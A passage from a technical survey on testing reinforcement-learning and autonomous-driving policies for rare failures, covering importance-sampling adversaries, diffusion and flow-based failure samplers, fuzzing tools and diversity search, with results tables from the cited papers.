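### Weighting disturbances by the danger ahead

The ideal adversary for estimating $p$ is different from one that seeks the most likely failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give its formula. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the policy eventually fails from state $s$ under natural disturbances. If disturbance $x$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the best proposal chooses it with probability

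$$q^*(x \mid s) = d(x \mid s)\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

This multiplies each disturbance's natural probability by the factor by which it changes the risk. The formula assumes that the disturbance fully determines the next state. At the robot's first step, $V(s)$ is 1.57%, and the proposal is:

| First push | Natural probability | Chance of a fall afterwards | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 0.9% | 51% |
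| Gentle, left or right | 10% | 5.6% | 36% |
| Hard, left or right | 0.2% | 100% | 13% |

After a gentle push to the left, the ideal adversary pushes gently left again 89% of the time. That episode's weight is its natural probability divided by its probability under the proposal, $0.0025/(0.179 \times 0.887)$, which is 0.0157, or exactly $p$. Every other fall has the same weight, because the values of $V$ for the intermediate states cancel when the weights of the steps are multiplied. Every episode under this proposal ends in a fall, so a single episode would give the correct answer.

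$V$ is unknown in practice, so Corso and colleagues approximate the proposal with two algorithms. One extends the cross-entropy method by using a neural network as the proposal. The other learns an estimate of $V$ and derives the proposal from it.

They tested both on a controller that balances an inverted pendulum for 20 steps against random torques. The controller failed about once in 40,000 to 50,000 episodes. The table gives the error in the estimate of $p$ after 50,000 episodes, averaged over ten repeats. "Discrete" means the adversary chose from five torques.

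| Method | Discrete, one proposal | Discrete, four proposals | Continuous, one proposal | Continuous, two proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 99% | n/a | 103% | n/a |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Cross-entropy, using the state | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |
| Learned estimate of $V$ | 43% | 37% | 56% | 30% |

The pendulum can fall left or right. In the continuous version, a single proposal tended to push it only one way, and the estimate was about half the true value. Using two proposals let each specialise in one direction and reduced the error to 10%. This is a practical fix for collapse, but the tester has to guess how many kinds of failure there are.

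Random testing would need roughly 2 to 3 million episodes to reach errors of 10% or 11%, so the reduction in episodes is around 40- to 65-fold. The true errors may be slightly smaller or larger than reported, because the reference values come from 5 million random episodes, which would contain only 100 to 130 failures. This makes the reference values uncertain by about 10%. A more serious limitation is that both algorithms failed in early trials when each disturbance consisted of many numbers.

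### Training only on critical moments

Describing traffic takes many variables at every step, and dangerous moments are rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues address both problems by removing most of the driving from the training data. A criticality measure estimates the risk of a crash within a short horizon, such as the next second. The method deletes every step where this risk is negligible and joins the remaining steps, so the reward at the end of the episode passes directly from one critical moment to the previous one.

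The first adversary controlled the eight nearest cars and was trained only to cause crashes, with a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The filter removed 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The adversary learned to cause crashes with the filter, but the same learning algorithm made no progress without it.

Filtering helps even though a crash-free episode earns no reward. The learning algorithm compares each outcome with a learned prediction, so errors in that prediction add noise in crash-free episodes too. When an episode ends in a crash, the algorithm without filtering also credits hundreds of manoeuvres that did not contribute to it.

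To estimate crash rates, Feng and colleagues gave the adversary a smaller role. At critical moments, it sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre. All other cars drive naturally. This keeps the importance weights from becoming extreme, because each step of natural driving contributes a ratio of 1.

The reward for an episode $x$ is $-c(x)\,w_\pi(x)\,w_b(x)$, where $c$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_\pi$ belongs to the proposal in training, and $w_b$ to a fixed proposal that generates the training episodes. Averaged over those episodes, $w_b$ cancels the effect of using the fixed proposal, which leaves

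$$-\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\!\left[c(x)\,w_\pi(x)^2\right].$$

Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the estimate, by the same argument as for the square-root proposal. When the researchers instead generated training episodes with the proposal they were training, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

The next table shows how many tests it took to bring the margin of error down to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

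| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

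On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The test counts leave out the simulations used to train the traffic. Those simulations matter less if testers can reuse the traffic, and Feng and colleagues applied the same traffic to a second simulated driving policy without retraining, speeding up testing by a factor of about 1,000.

They checked the 400-metre highway result against 234 million episodes of natural traffic, and the overall crash rates agreed. At the measured rate, those episodes would contain about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in the trained traffic. Agreement on the total is good evidence, but 37 crashes are too few to check each type of crash closely.

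The method also depends on recognising danger in advance. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe this risk for an earlier method that also intervenes only at critical moments, which it identifies using a model that stands in for the car under test. If the real car is unsafe in situations that the model handles well, the traffic rarely creates those situations and the estimated crash rate may be too low. A test of 156 runs could then give a small margin of error and still miss a whole type of crash, like the crouched falls that misled the failure predictor. Yang and colleagues combine several models and adjust the weight of each as test results come in.

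### Trained opponents

In a competitive game, the adversary can be the other player. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained adversarial opponents for simulated humanoids. In one game, where a runner has to get past a blocker, an ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% without standing up. The runner observes the blocker's position, and the strange positions of the blocker's limbs led the runner's network to choose bad actions.

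*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the best-known case, an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group because KataGo does not defend it in time. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and could still win when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

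KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests two of the defended versions. A retrained opponent won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developers then added games from the new attacks to the training data, but another retrained opponent won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture, but newly trained opponents beat those defences too.

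The defences did make the attacks less successful, and may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The defeats are also valid failures, because a human can easily play the positions correctly. But a 65% win rate against KataGo is not an estimate of how often it loses in ordinary use.

How often KataGo would lose this way also depends on how often it would meet such an opponent, which is unknown. An attack that wins 65% of the time would cause 0.65 losses per million games if one opponent in a million used it, and 65,000 if one in ten did. Adaptive stress testing includes a model of how often each disturbance occurs, but these opponents were trained only to win. Lipkis and Agogino point out that testers who want realistic failures from such an opponent have to limit how much it can disrupt, often with a handpicked rule.

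The measured frequency of a failure may change once people know how to cause it. Go players can learn a winning attack from a published paper, whereas publishing a robot's weakness to wind doesn't affect how often that wind occurs. For a policy that will face people with a reason to defeat it, the frequency of an attack in past games is therefore a poor guide to future risk, and a tester may care more about whether any opponent can win reliably.

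## Sampling the full range of likely failures

A trained adversary tends to produce the same failure repeatedly, but an engineer deciding which of a policy's faults to fix first needs a sample in which each kind of failure appears about as often as it would in operation. Several recent methods produce such samples with generative models, the kind of neural network used in image generators.

### The failure distribution

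The failure distribution is the operating distribution restricted to episodes that fail. Let $x$ stand for all the disturbances in an episode and $s(x)$ for the robustness score, with failure at or below a score of $\gamma$. Then

$$p_X(x \mid \text{failure}) = \begin{cases} p_X(x)/p & \text{if } s(x)\le\gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Safe episodes drop out, and failing ones keep their relative frequencies. Dividing by the failure probability $p$ makes the total come to 1.

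The example robot falls after one hard push or two gentle pushes in a row in the same direction. Two gentle pushes cause 62% of its falls and hard pushes cause 38%, with left and right equally common. The most likely sequence, two gentle pushes to the left at the start, accounts for only 16% of falls, so an adversary that has learned just that sequence never produces the other 84%.

Sampling this distribution is harder than finding one failure. A search can stop at the first failing episode, since that episode alone proves that the policy can fail. A sampler has to reach every separate region of failures and visit each in the right proportion, and its samples don't reveal whether it has missed a region. The usual check is to compare them with failures from random testing, which requires all the episodes that the method was meant to avoid running. Episodes also have many dimensions. Six sensor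 errors at each of 200 steps make 1,200 numbers per episode, too many for a bell curve to fit well or for small random moves to explore quickly.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to each example in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a new example, the network starts from pure noise and works backwards. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train such a model to generate sequences of disturbances. The network also receives a target robustness score, so a tester can ask for a sequence that brings the system close to failure or all the way there. The method works as follows:

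1. Draw a batch of disturbance sequences from the operating distribution, run the episodes and record their scores. Train the model on them, and set a threshold that separates the most dangerous half from the rest.
2. Pick target scores at random between the threshold and the point of failure. Generate one sequence for each target.
3. Run these episodes and record the scores they actually reach.
4. Add the results to the data from earlier rounds. Retrain the model on every sequence that scores below the threshold, using its real score as the input.
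5. Tighten the threshold so that it separates the most dangerous half of the newest batch.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the point of failure.

The rising standard comes from the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent many separate kinds of failure at once. The target score also speeds up learning. On a simple two-variable problem, the method took four rounds with the target score and eight without it.

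This procedure relies on the target score to keep sequences in the right proportions, whereas the cross-entropy method weights episodes by how likely they are in operation. If the model has learned the correct mix of sequences at each score, its new sequences preserve that mix, however many it generates at each score. But if the model slightly overproduces one kind of failure, the next round trains on the skewed sample and may make the skew worse. The procedure does not guarantee that its samples match the failure distribution, so researchers have to measure how well they match. It also does not estimate $p$.

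Like the cross-entropy method, it also needs an informative score. Khandait and colleagues state the requirement precisely for a related method, which multiplies the probability density of each simulated run by $e^{\beta S}$, where $S$ is a learned danger score and $\beta>0$. This makes failures more common exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta S}\mid\text{failure}] > \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta S}\mid\text{no failure}].$$

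In tests on a simulated car gearbox that was supposed to hold each gear for at least 2.5 seconds, the method never found a violation for two of the four gears, because many different throttle and brake inputs received the same score. An older tool found violations for all four.

### Comparisons with other methods

Delecki and colleagues tested diffusion sampling on five problems, most of which involve far more variables than the tests described so far.

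| Problem | Random numbers per episode | Failures per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable function | 2 | 3.6 |
| Inverted pendulum | 100 | 210 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 200 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 0.56 |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1,200 | 110 |

The paper gives 35 per million for the two-variable function, which seems to be a slip. The exact value is 3.6 per million, which Sinha and colleagues also report for this function.

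For comparison, the researchers collected 1,000 real failures per problem by random testing. For the lander, which fails if it touches down outside its landing pad, this took 2 billion episodes, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. They then ran diffusion sampling, the cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing with the same number of simulations each, either 50,000 or 100,000. The cross-entropy method used a proposal distribution with two peaks.

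After training, each method generated 1,000 episodes. Coverage is the share of real failures that have at least one generated episode closer to them than their fifth-nearest other real failure. The table shows the two problems with the most variables.

| Method | Lander: episodes that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: episodes that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
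| Cross-entropy method | 0% | n/a | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

A tester who ran 100,000 random episodes would have about a 5% chance of seeing the lander fail even once. The diffusion model used the same number of episodes and made the lander fail two times out of three, and these failures covered most of the ways it actually fails. Adaptive stress testing caused failures more often, but nearly all of them were similar.

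The F-16 figures are averages over five repeats, and the results for adaptive stress testing varied widely from one repeat to the next. Their standard deviation was 49 percentage points, roughly what would result if the adversary nearly always succeeded in two repeats and never did in the other three. The diffusion model's standard deviation was 3.5 points. It took 7.6 hours to train, compared with 12.9 for the adversary and 0.7 for the cross-entropy method.

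These results come from hand-designed controllers, not neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each problem had a fixed starting state. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed the second restriction in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* by giving the model the vehicles' initial positions and speeds as well as the target score. Their test car, which also follows a fixed rule, approaches a four-way intersection from the south with errors in its readings of another car's position and speed. The researchers trained a separate model for each direction the other car could come from.

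| Other car comes from | Real failures per million | Diffusion: episodes that fail | Cross-entropy: episodes that fail | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 80% | n/a |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 43% | 24% |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 78% | 38% |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 90% | 48% |

When both cars came from the south, the cross-entropy method found no failures, while random testing found 1,028 in 707 million episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method's proposal distribution, a single bell curve, because the failures in this scenario are widely scattered and no one kind dominates.

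The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. From the north, diffusion sampling produced failures only about six times as often as random testing, compared with 17 times for the cross-entropy method. Wang and colleagues explain that a model covering more kinds of failure has to try some sequences that are less certain to cause one. From the west, though, the diffusion model missed more than half of the real failures by this measure. The probabilities are a poor guide to real cars, because the researchers set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of collisions.

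### Better proposals for estimating the failure probability

Importance sampling needs the exact density of each sample under the proposal, which is laborious to compute for a diffusion model. A normalizing flow avoids this difficulty. It is a generative neural network that reshapes a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, into a complicated one through reversible steps, which let the tester calculate the density of any sample.

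Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling uses flows to connect the operating distribution to the failure distribution through a series of intermediate ones:

$$\rho_k(x) = p_X(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\, s(x)-\gamma)\big).$$

At $\beta_0=0$ this is the operating distribution. As $\beta_k$ grows, safe episodes lose weight, the safest ones fastest. The method estimates the ratio between the total weights of each pair of neighbouring distributions, and multiplies the ratios to get $p$, with a final correction for samples that have not yet failed. Each estimate is accurate only if the two distributions overlap. The flow maps both distributions close to the same bell curve, which increases the overlap without the extra simulations that more intermediate stages would require.

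Besides reducing error, the method let Sinha and colleagues distinguish two racing policies with similar average rewards, 903 and 899. One had catastrophic runs about 2.6 times as often as the other. Random testing on the same budget could not tell them apart at the most extreme levels of failure. The MountainCar result is also a warning about the assumptions in formal proofs. Other researchers had proved that the neural network controller would succeed from a range of starting positions if the car started at rest. With a small random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million.

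In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a flow on the outcomes of ordinary simulations and then search its latent space, where the flow maps those outcomes to a simple bell curve. A bell-curve proposal can cover separate kinds of failure more easily there because the gaps between them are less of an obstacle. For a simulated racing car, cross-entropy estimates of $p$ made this way were 4% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, compared with 66 points without the flow.

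Results on the other two systems were worse. For a simple wheeled robot, the estimates were 48% too high, while one of the methods without a flow was only 6% too high. For an F-16, they were 61% too low, though the methods without a flow missed almost all of the risk. The F-16 failed about once in 230 simulations, so the million simulations used to train its flow would have contained around 4,300 failures. Counting those would give $p$ to within a few per cent. The flow would be worth training only for much rarer failures, which the experiments did not include.

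*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) keeps bell curves but simplifies them. A full bell curve over 202 variables has 20,503 variances and correlations, and the paper's mixtures contain eight curves. With full curves, the cross-entropy method has to estimate all of these numbers from the 2,000 most dangerous episodes in each batch. The paper instead uses low-rank curves, each of which takes about 1,600 numbers because it varies freely along only eight directions and by one shared amount in every other direction.

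On two benchmark problems with 40 to 200 variables, cross-entropy estimates from low-rank bell curves averaged within 2.4% of the true $p$, while those from full bell curves were more than 99% too low. In an F-16 test with errors in the roll and pitch sensors, the full curves found only stalls. The low-rank curves found both stalls and crashes into the ground, but their estimates were still 49% too low on average. Random testing with the same number of episodes, 69,000, would have found about 42 failures and estimated $p$ with a standard error of 15%.

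Two papers from autumn 2026 develop these approaches further. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses several flows together as a proposal distribution. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and Williams (2026) guide a population of weighted samples through a diffusion model to generate rare events and estimate their probability. For events with probabilities between one in a thousand and one in 100,000, they report speed-ups of 9 to 1,413 times over random sampling. They tested the method on a toy problem and a climate model, where the diffusion model is the simulator, which is a different problem from finding failures of a policy in an ordinary simulator.

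### A commercial truck planner

Most of these methods had been shown to work only on academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, a developer of such trucks, supported the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper. The planner uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among possible paths, then optimises the chosen one for safety and comfort. It is therefore not a reinforcement learning policy, but both methods treat it as a black box and would test a trained policy in the same way.

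In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every time step, the tester adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres.

Warner and colleagues treat this noise as the worst that a safety specification would allow; they did not measure it on a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That argument is weaker for errors that persist, because the noise model draws a fresh error at each step, making a small but steady shift in one direction extremely unlikely. A real sensor could have such a shift, and it might do more harm than larger errors that cancel out.

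Random testing found no collisions in 2,000 episodes over 26 hours. A standard academic driver model crashed in 40% of its random tests. The researchers then trained the adversary and the diffusion model on 1,000 episodes each and evaluated both on 300 more.

| Measure | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
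| Average log-probability of the noise | n/a | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | n/a | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | n/a | $0.02 | $0.52 |

The 94.6% and 3.1% figures are collision rates under noise that a method chose because it was dangerous, so neither is the planner's failure rate. Converting such a percentage into $p$ requires importance weights, and Warner and colleagues do not report a weighted estimate.

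Only the random episodes put an upper limit on $p$, which by the rule of three is about one collision in 670 episodes. That limit applies to this manoeuvre with this noise, not to crashes per mile on real roads.

The log-probabilities suggest that the adversary relied on much stranger noise. They are hard to compare exactly because each is a sum over the time steps up to the collision, so an earlier crash has fewer terms. But Warner and colleagues found that the noise in the diffusion model's collisions was about as likely as the noise in random episodes, which run to the end, so longer episodes cannot explain the adversary's much lower log-probability. When the researchers moved the cut-in five metres closer or farther away, the adversary also caused a collision in all 100 episodes at each distance. Because the noise was so improbable, this consistency is better evidence of the adversary's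 power than of the planner's weaknesses.

### Unavoidable collisions and groups of failures

The diffusion model's 300 episodes contained nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. For each collision, Warner and colleagues calculated the deceleration the truck would have needed to avoid the crash. If two vehicles are 5 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second, for example, the rear one has to brake at 10 metres per second squared. The truck can brake at 7 at most. Four of the collisions required harder braking than that, so they judged those four unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner.

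The result of this test depends on when it is applied. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The other vehicle may have cut in so late that no driver could have stopped, or the truck may have missed an earlier chance to slow down. The collision is an invalid failure only in the first case, and the braking figure alone does not show which case occurred.

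To find out what the failures had in common, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. They applied it to 300 failures from the adversary because the nine from the diffusion model were too few. Each failure is a long sequence of position errors, which the analysis reduces to a few numbers that measure how strongly each pattern is present. The researchers then sorted the failures into three groups with K-means, a clustering algorithm, and reversed the reduction to reconstruct a typical noise sequence for each group, which they call an "eigenfailure".

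Replaying these sequences caused a collision in every scenario tested, including ones slightly different from the original. The patterns were strongest just before impact, and errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. An engineer could use this to decide which sensor errors to reduce first.

However, the three groups are only a rough summary, because the first three patterns explained just 40% of the variation and K-means always produces as many groups as the user requests. The adversary also tended to add an unnecessary rightward error just before impact, although the collision requires a leftward one. Because the adversary was prone to repeating similar failures, the size of each group does not show how common that kind of failure would be in operation.

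## Fuzzing, diversity search and tests ordered by task difficulty

The failure samplers need a model of how likely each disturbance is. Engineers who test ordinary software rarely have one, so they feed a program many varied inputs and watch for crashes, a practice called fuzzing. Several research groups have adapted fuzzing and related search methods to policies. The tester needs only a range of legal initial conditions and usually doesn't intervene after the episode begins. In this literature, random testing usually means drawing initial conditions uniformly from that range.

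These methods search for failures but do not estimate the failure probability $p$. A failure they find may start from a situation that almost never occurs in operation. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next initial condition.

### MDPFuzz

A fuzzer for ordinary software keeps a pool of inputs and makes small random changes to them. It saves a changed input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. Code coverage does not help with a neural network, which runs the same code for every input. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) replaced it with the total reward of an episode and its sequence of states, both of which a tester can observe from outside the network.

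MDPFuzz changes only the initial condition, because changing a state halfway through would break the continuity of the episode. A single bad decision also rarely matters. Pang and colleagues showed this by forcing a driving policy to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of ten-second drives. Altering one frame in 100 caused no collisions in 1,000 drives, and when half of the frames were altered, only 11.5% of drives ended in a collision. Counting every changed decision as a fault would therefore raise many false alarms.

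The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw initial conditions at random, run an episode from each and put them in a pool.
2. Measure the sensitivity of each one by running another episode from a slightly altered copy.
3. Pick an initial condition from the pool, with probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Change it slightly at random, check that the result is legal and run an episode from this "mutant".
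5. If the policy fails, record the failure.
6. If it does not fail, add the mutant to the pool if its reward is lower than its parent's or its state sequence looks new. Measure the sensitivity of any mutant added.
7. Repeat from step 3 until time runs out.

Let $r$ be the total reward from an initial condition, and $r_\Delta$ the reward after shifting that condition by a small random amount $\Delta$. The sensitivity is

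$$\frac{|r-r_\Delta|}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}.$$

For example, if moving a car by 0.1 metres changes the reward by 5, the sensitivity is 50. In a pool of three initial conditions with sensitivities of 50, 30 and 20, MDPFuzz would pick the first with 50% probability. The formula counts a rise in reward the same as a fall, so MDPFuzz favours initial conditions where small changes affect the reward most, even if they increase it.

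To decide whether a state sequence $s_0,\ldots,s_{M-1}$ looks new, MDPFuzz estimates its probability density from the sequences it has already seen. By the Markov property, each state depends only on the one before, so the density is

$$p(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{M-1} g_k, \qquad g_k=\frac{p(s_{k-1},s_k)}{p(s_{k-1})}.$$

MDPFuzz estimates the density of a state sequence with two Gaussian mixture models (weighted sums of bell curves), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A sequence counts as new if its density is below a threshold. In an example from Pang and colleagues, the threshold is 0.01 and a mutant produces a sequence with a density of 0.008. MDPFuzz keeps the mutant and updates the mixture models, which raises the sequence's density to 0.048. Similar sequences then no longer count as new, so later mutants that produce them have to lower the reward to enter the pool.

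This calculation took 0.25 seconds for a driving sequence, however many sequences came before it. Comparing the sequence directly with 3,000 stored ones took 157 seconds.

A fixed threshold is unreliable for long episodes, however. The product of 100 ratios $g_k$ is 0.006 if each ratio is 0.95 and 132 if each is 1.05, so a small bias in the mixture models can determine whether a sequence counts as new. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, report that the released code caps each ratio at 1, which prevents very large products but makes long episodes look newer than short ones. They also studied a simpler version that drops the mixture models and keeps a mutant only if its reward falls.

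MDPFuzz should find failures faster than random testing if reward declines gradually as initial conditions get closer to failure, because a series of small changes can then lead to one. Reward often doesn't decline this way for reliable policies. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful Cart Pole episode earns the same reward. A safe mutant therefore never scores below its safe parent, and a safe initial condition has zero sensitivity unless the altered copy used to measure it fails. Reward then only separates failures from successes, so the density estimate is all that still guides the search.

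### CureFuzz and novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz keeps most of this procedure but measures novelty with two small neural networks. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, give the first network random weights that never change. They train the second to reproduce the first one's output on the states that appear during testing. The novelty of a state $s$ is the remaining error,

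$$\lVert T(s)-P(s)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the fixed network and $P$ is the trained one. An episode's novelty is the average over its states.

The fixed network's output is meaningless in itself, but the second network's error in predicting it helps identify unfamiliar states, because the second network was trained only on familiar ones. The algorithm contains no model of the environment, although the paper's introduction describes this process as predicting the states that follow.

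CureFuzz picks an initial condition with probability proportional to

$$E = e^{-\alpha r}+e^{\beta i}+\gamma d,$$

where $r$ is the total reward, $i$ is the novelty, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The last quantity, $d$, is the distance between the final state of the episode and the final state of a slightly altered copy. He and colleagues call it "robustness", although a large value means that a small change had a large effect. A safe mutant joins the pool if its novelty exceeds a threshold or its reward is lower than its parent's.

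This formula can still distinguish between safe episodes with identical rewards, because their novelty and final states may differ. But the relative sizes of its terms depend heavily on the constants. If rewards are around 300 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first term is about $10^{-13}$, so reward has practically no effect on which initial condition CureFuzz picks.

The search has an advantage if unfamiliar states lead to failure more often than familiar ones. That is plausible for situations that were rare in the policy's training, but CureFuzz measures how new a state is to the tester, and a state that is new to the tester may have appeared thousands of times in training.

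### SeqDivFuzz and early stopping

Another way to find more failures in the same time is to stop episodes early when they seem unlikely to reveal anything new. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes how SeqDivFuzz does this. It samples a set of reference state sequences, called golden sequences, and compares each episode with them while the episode is running. It does so with a Siamese network, in which two copies of the same neural network each process one sequence so that their outputs can be compared. It then uses a voting rule to decide whether to continue the episode or stop it as a near-repeat.

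Early stopping can also discard failures. Suppose that a full episode lasts 300 steps and the tool stops 90% of episodes after 60. The average episode then takes 84 steps, so the tester can start 3.6 times as many episodes in the same number of steps. But if the tool also stops 90% of the episodes that would have failed, the tester sees only 36% as many failures as with random testing. The tool finds more failures than random testing only if it stops fewer than 72% of the episodes that would have failed, and the limit is lower still when the time spent on comparisons is counted.

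The method therefore depends on the early part of an episode showing whether the rest will be different, as when a car starts in an unusual traffic pattern. It does not suit the robot that falls after two gentle pushes in a row, because an episode that ends in a fall looks ordinary until the second push.

### Quality-diversity search

A tester can find hundreds of crashes that all have the same cause. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for different faults instead of as many failures as possible. They use quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary algorithm that robotics researchers had used to find many different policies for the same task. They keep the policy fixed and vary the initial condition.

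The tester first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that describes how the policy acted. For the lunar lander, Mazouni and colleagues used the horizontal position and vertical speed at which it first touched the ground. They divided the possible values into a 50-by-50 grid. For each cell $b$, the search looks for the initial condition with the lowest total reward:

$$x^*(b) = \arg\min_{x\,:\,b(x)=b} r(x).$$

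The best-known algorithm of this type, MAP-Elites, fills the grid as follows:

1. Run episodes from random initial conditions and record the behaviour and reward of each.
2. Place each initial condition in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick initial conditions from the grid, change them slightly and run new episodes.
4. If a new initial condition lands in an empty cell, keep it. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever one earned the lower reward.
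5. Repeat from step 3.

Suppose a start that earns 120 makes the lander touch down slowly on the far left. A start that earns 80 with the same kind of landing would replace that start in the archive, but could not replace a fast landing on the right. One easy kind of crash therefore cannot fill the whole archive. The rule can also remove a failure if a slow but safe episode in the same cell earns less, so a tester should keep a separate log of failures.

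Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which ignores reward. It scores each initial condition by the average distance between the behaviour it produces and the three most similar behaviours found so far. They considered it promising for testing because the tester may know only whether a run failed.

Quality-diversity search has an advantage when low reward is a sign that the policy is close to failure and the descriptor separates the ways the policy can fail. Choosing a good descriptor takes knowledge of the task. The lunar lander's descriptor covers only first contact, so two episodes count as different behaviours if the lander touches down in different places, even if it later hits the same ridge in both. If all failures fall in one cell, the search spends most of its effort on other cells.

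The original method fixes all the randomness in the simulator, so each initial condition always produces the same behaviour. In a later journal article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the method to random outcomes. They also use that randomness to define a behaviour space that does not depend on the task.

### Generative testing with a diffusion model

Random changes to an initial condition can easily produce an illegal one, such as two cars in the same place. A generative model trained on legal examples mostly avoids this. *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to produce test cases. Other researchers call this method G-Model.

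According to Kang and colleagues, the model that generates the tests first learns the distribution of normal test inputs. Li and colleagues then fine-tune it with a reward for producing episodes that end in new states. Each round of tests changes the model, so the next round drifts away from normal cases.

Unlike the diffusion-based failure sampling described earlier, G-Model does not need a robustness score. It is also not designed to sample failures in their natural proportions, so its samples do not show how common each kind is.

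G-Model relies on failures having unusual final states. This makes sense for a car that ends up off the road, but the reward does not distinguish unusual failures from unusual successes. He et al. object that measuring only the final state ignores the hundreds of states before it. For example, two humanoids that fall for different reasons may end up in the same position on the floor.

*Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) proposes using a large language model to make testing more efficient and the test scenarios more varied.

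### Search from boundary states

In some tasks, one wrong move makes failure inevitable. For example, a video game character who runs off a ledge may be unable to avoid the pit below. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) search for the last points where such mistakes are avoidable and test the policy there. They call a state "bad" if every policy is certain to fail from it. A boundary state is not bad, but a single action there can lead to a bad state.

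To find boundary states, a depth-first search solves the task without using the policy. It follows each route until it reaches an unsafe state, then backtracks to the most recent state with an untried action. It stops when it reaches the goal.

In the paper's example, the search goes from state 0 to state 1 and then explores states 2 to 5, which are all dead ends. It returns to state 1, tries another action and moves through state 6 to state 7. After another dead end in states 8 and 9, it returns to state 7 and reaches the goal, state 10. The solving path is 0, 1, 6, 7, 10. States 1 and 7 are the boundary states because the search backtracked to them.

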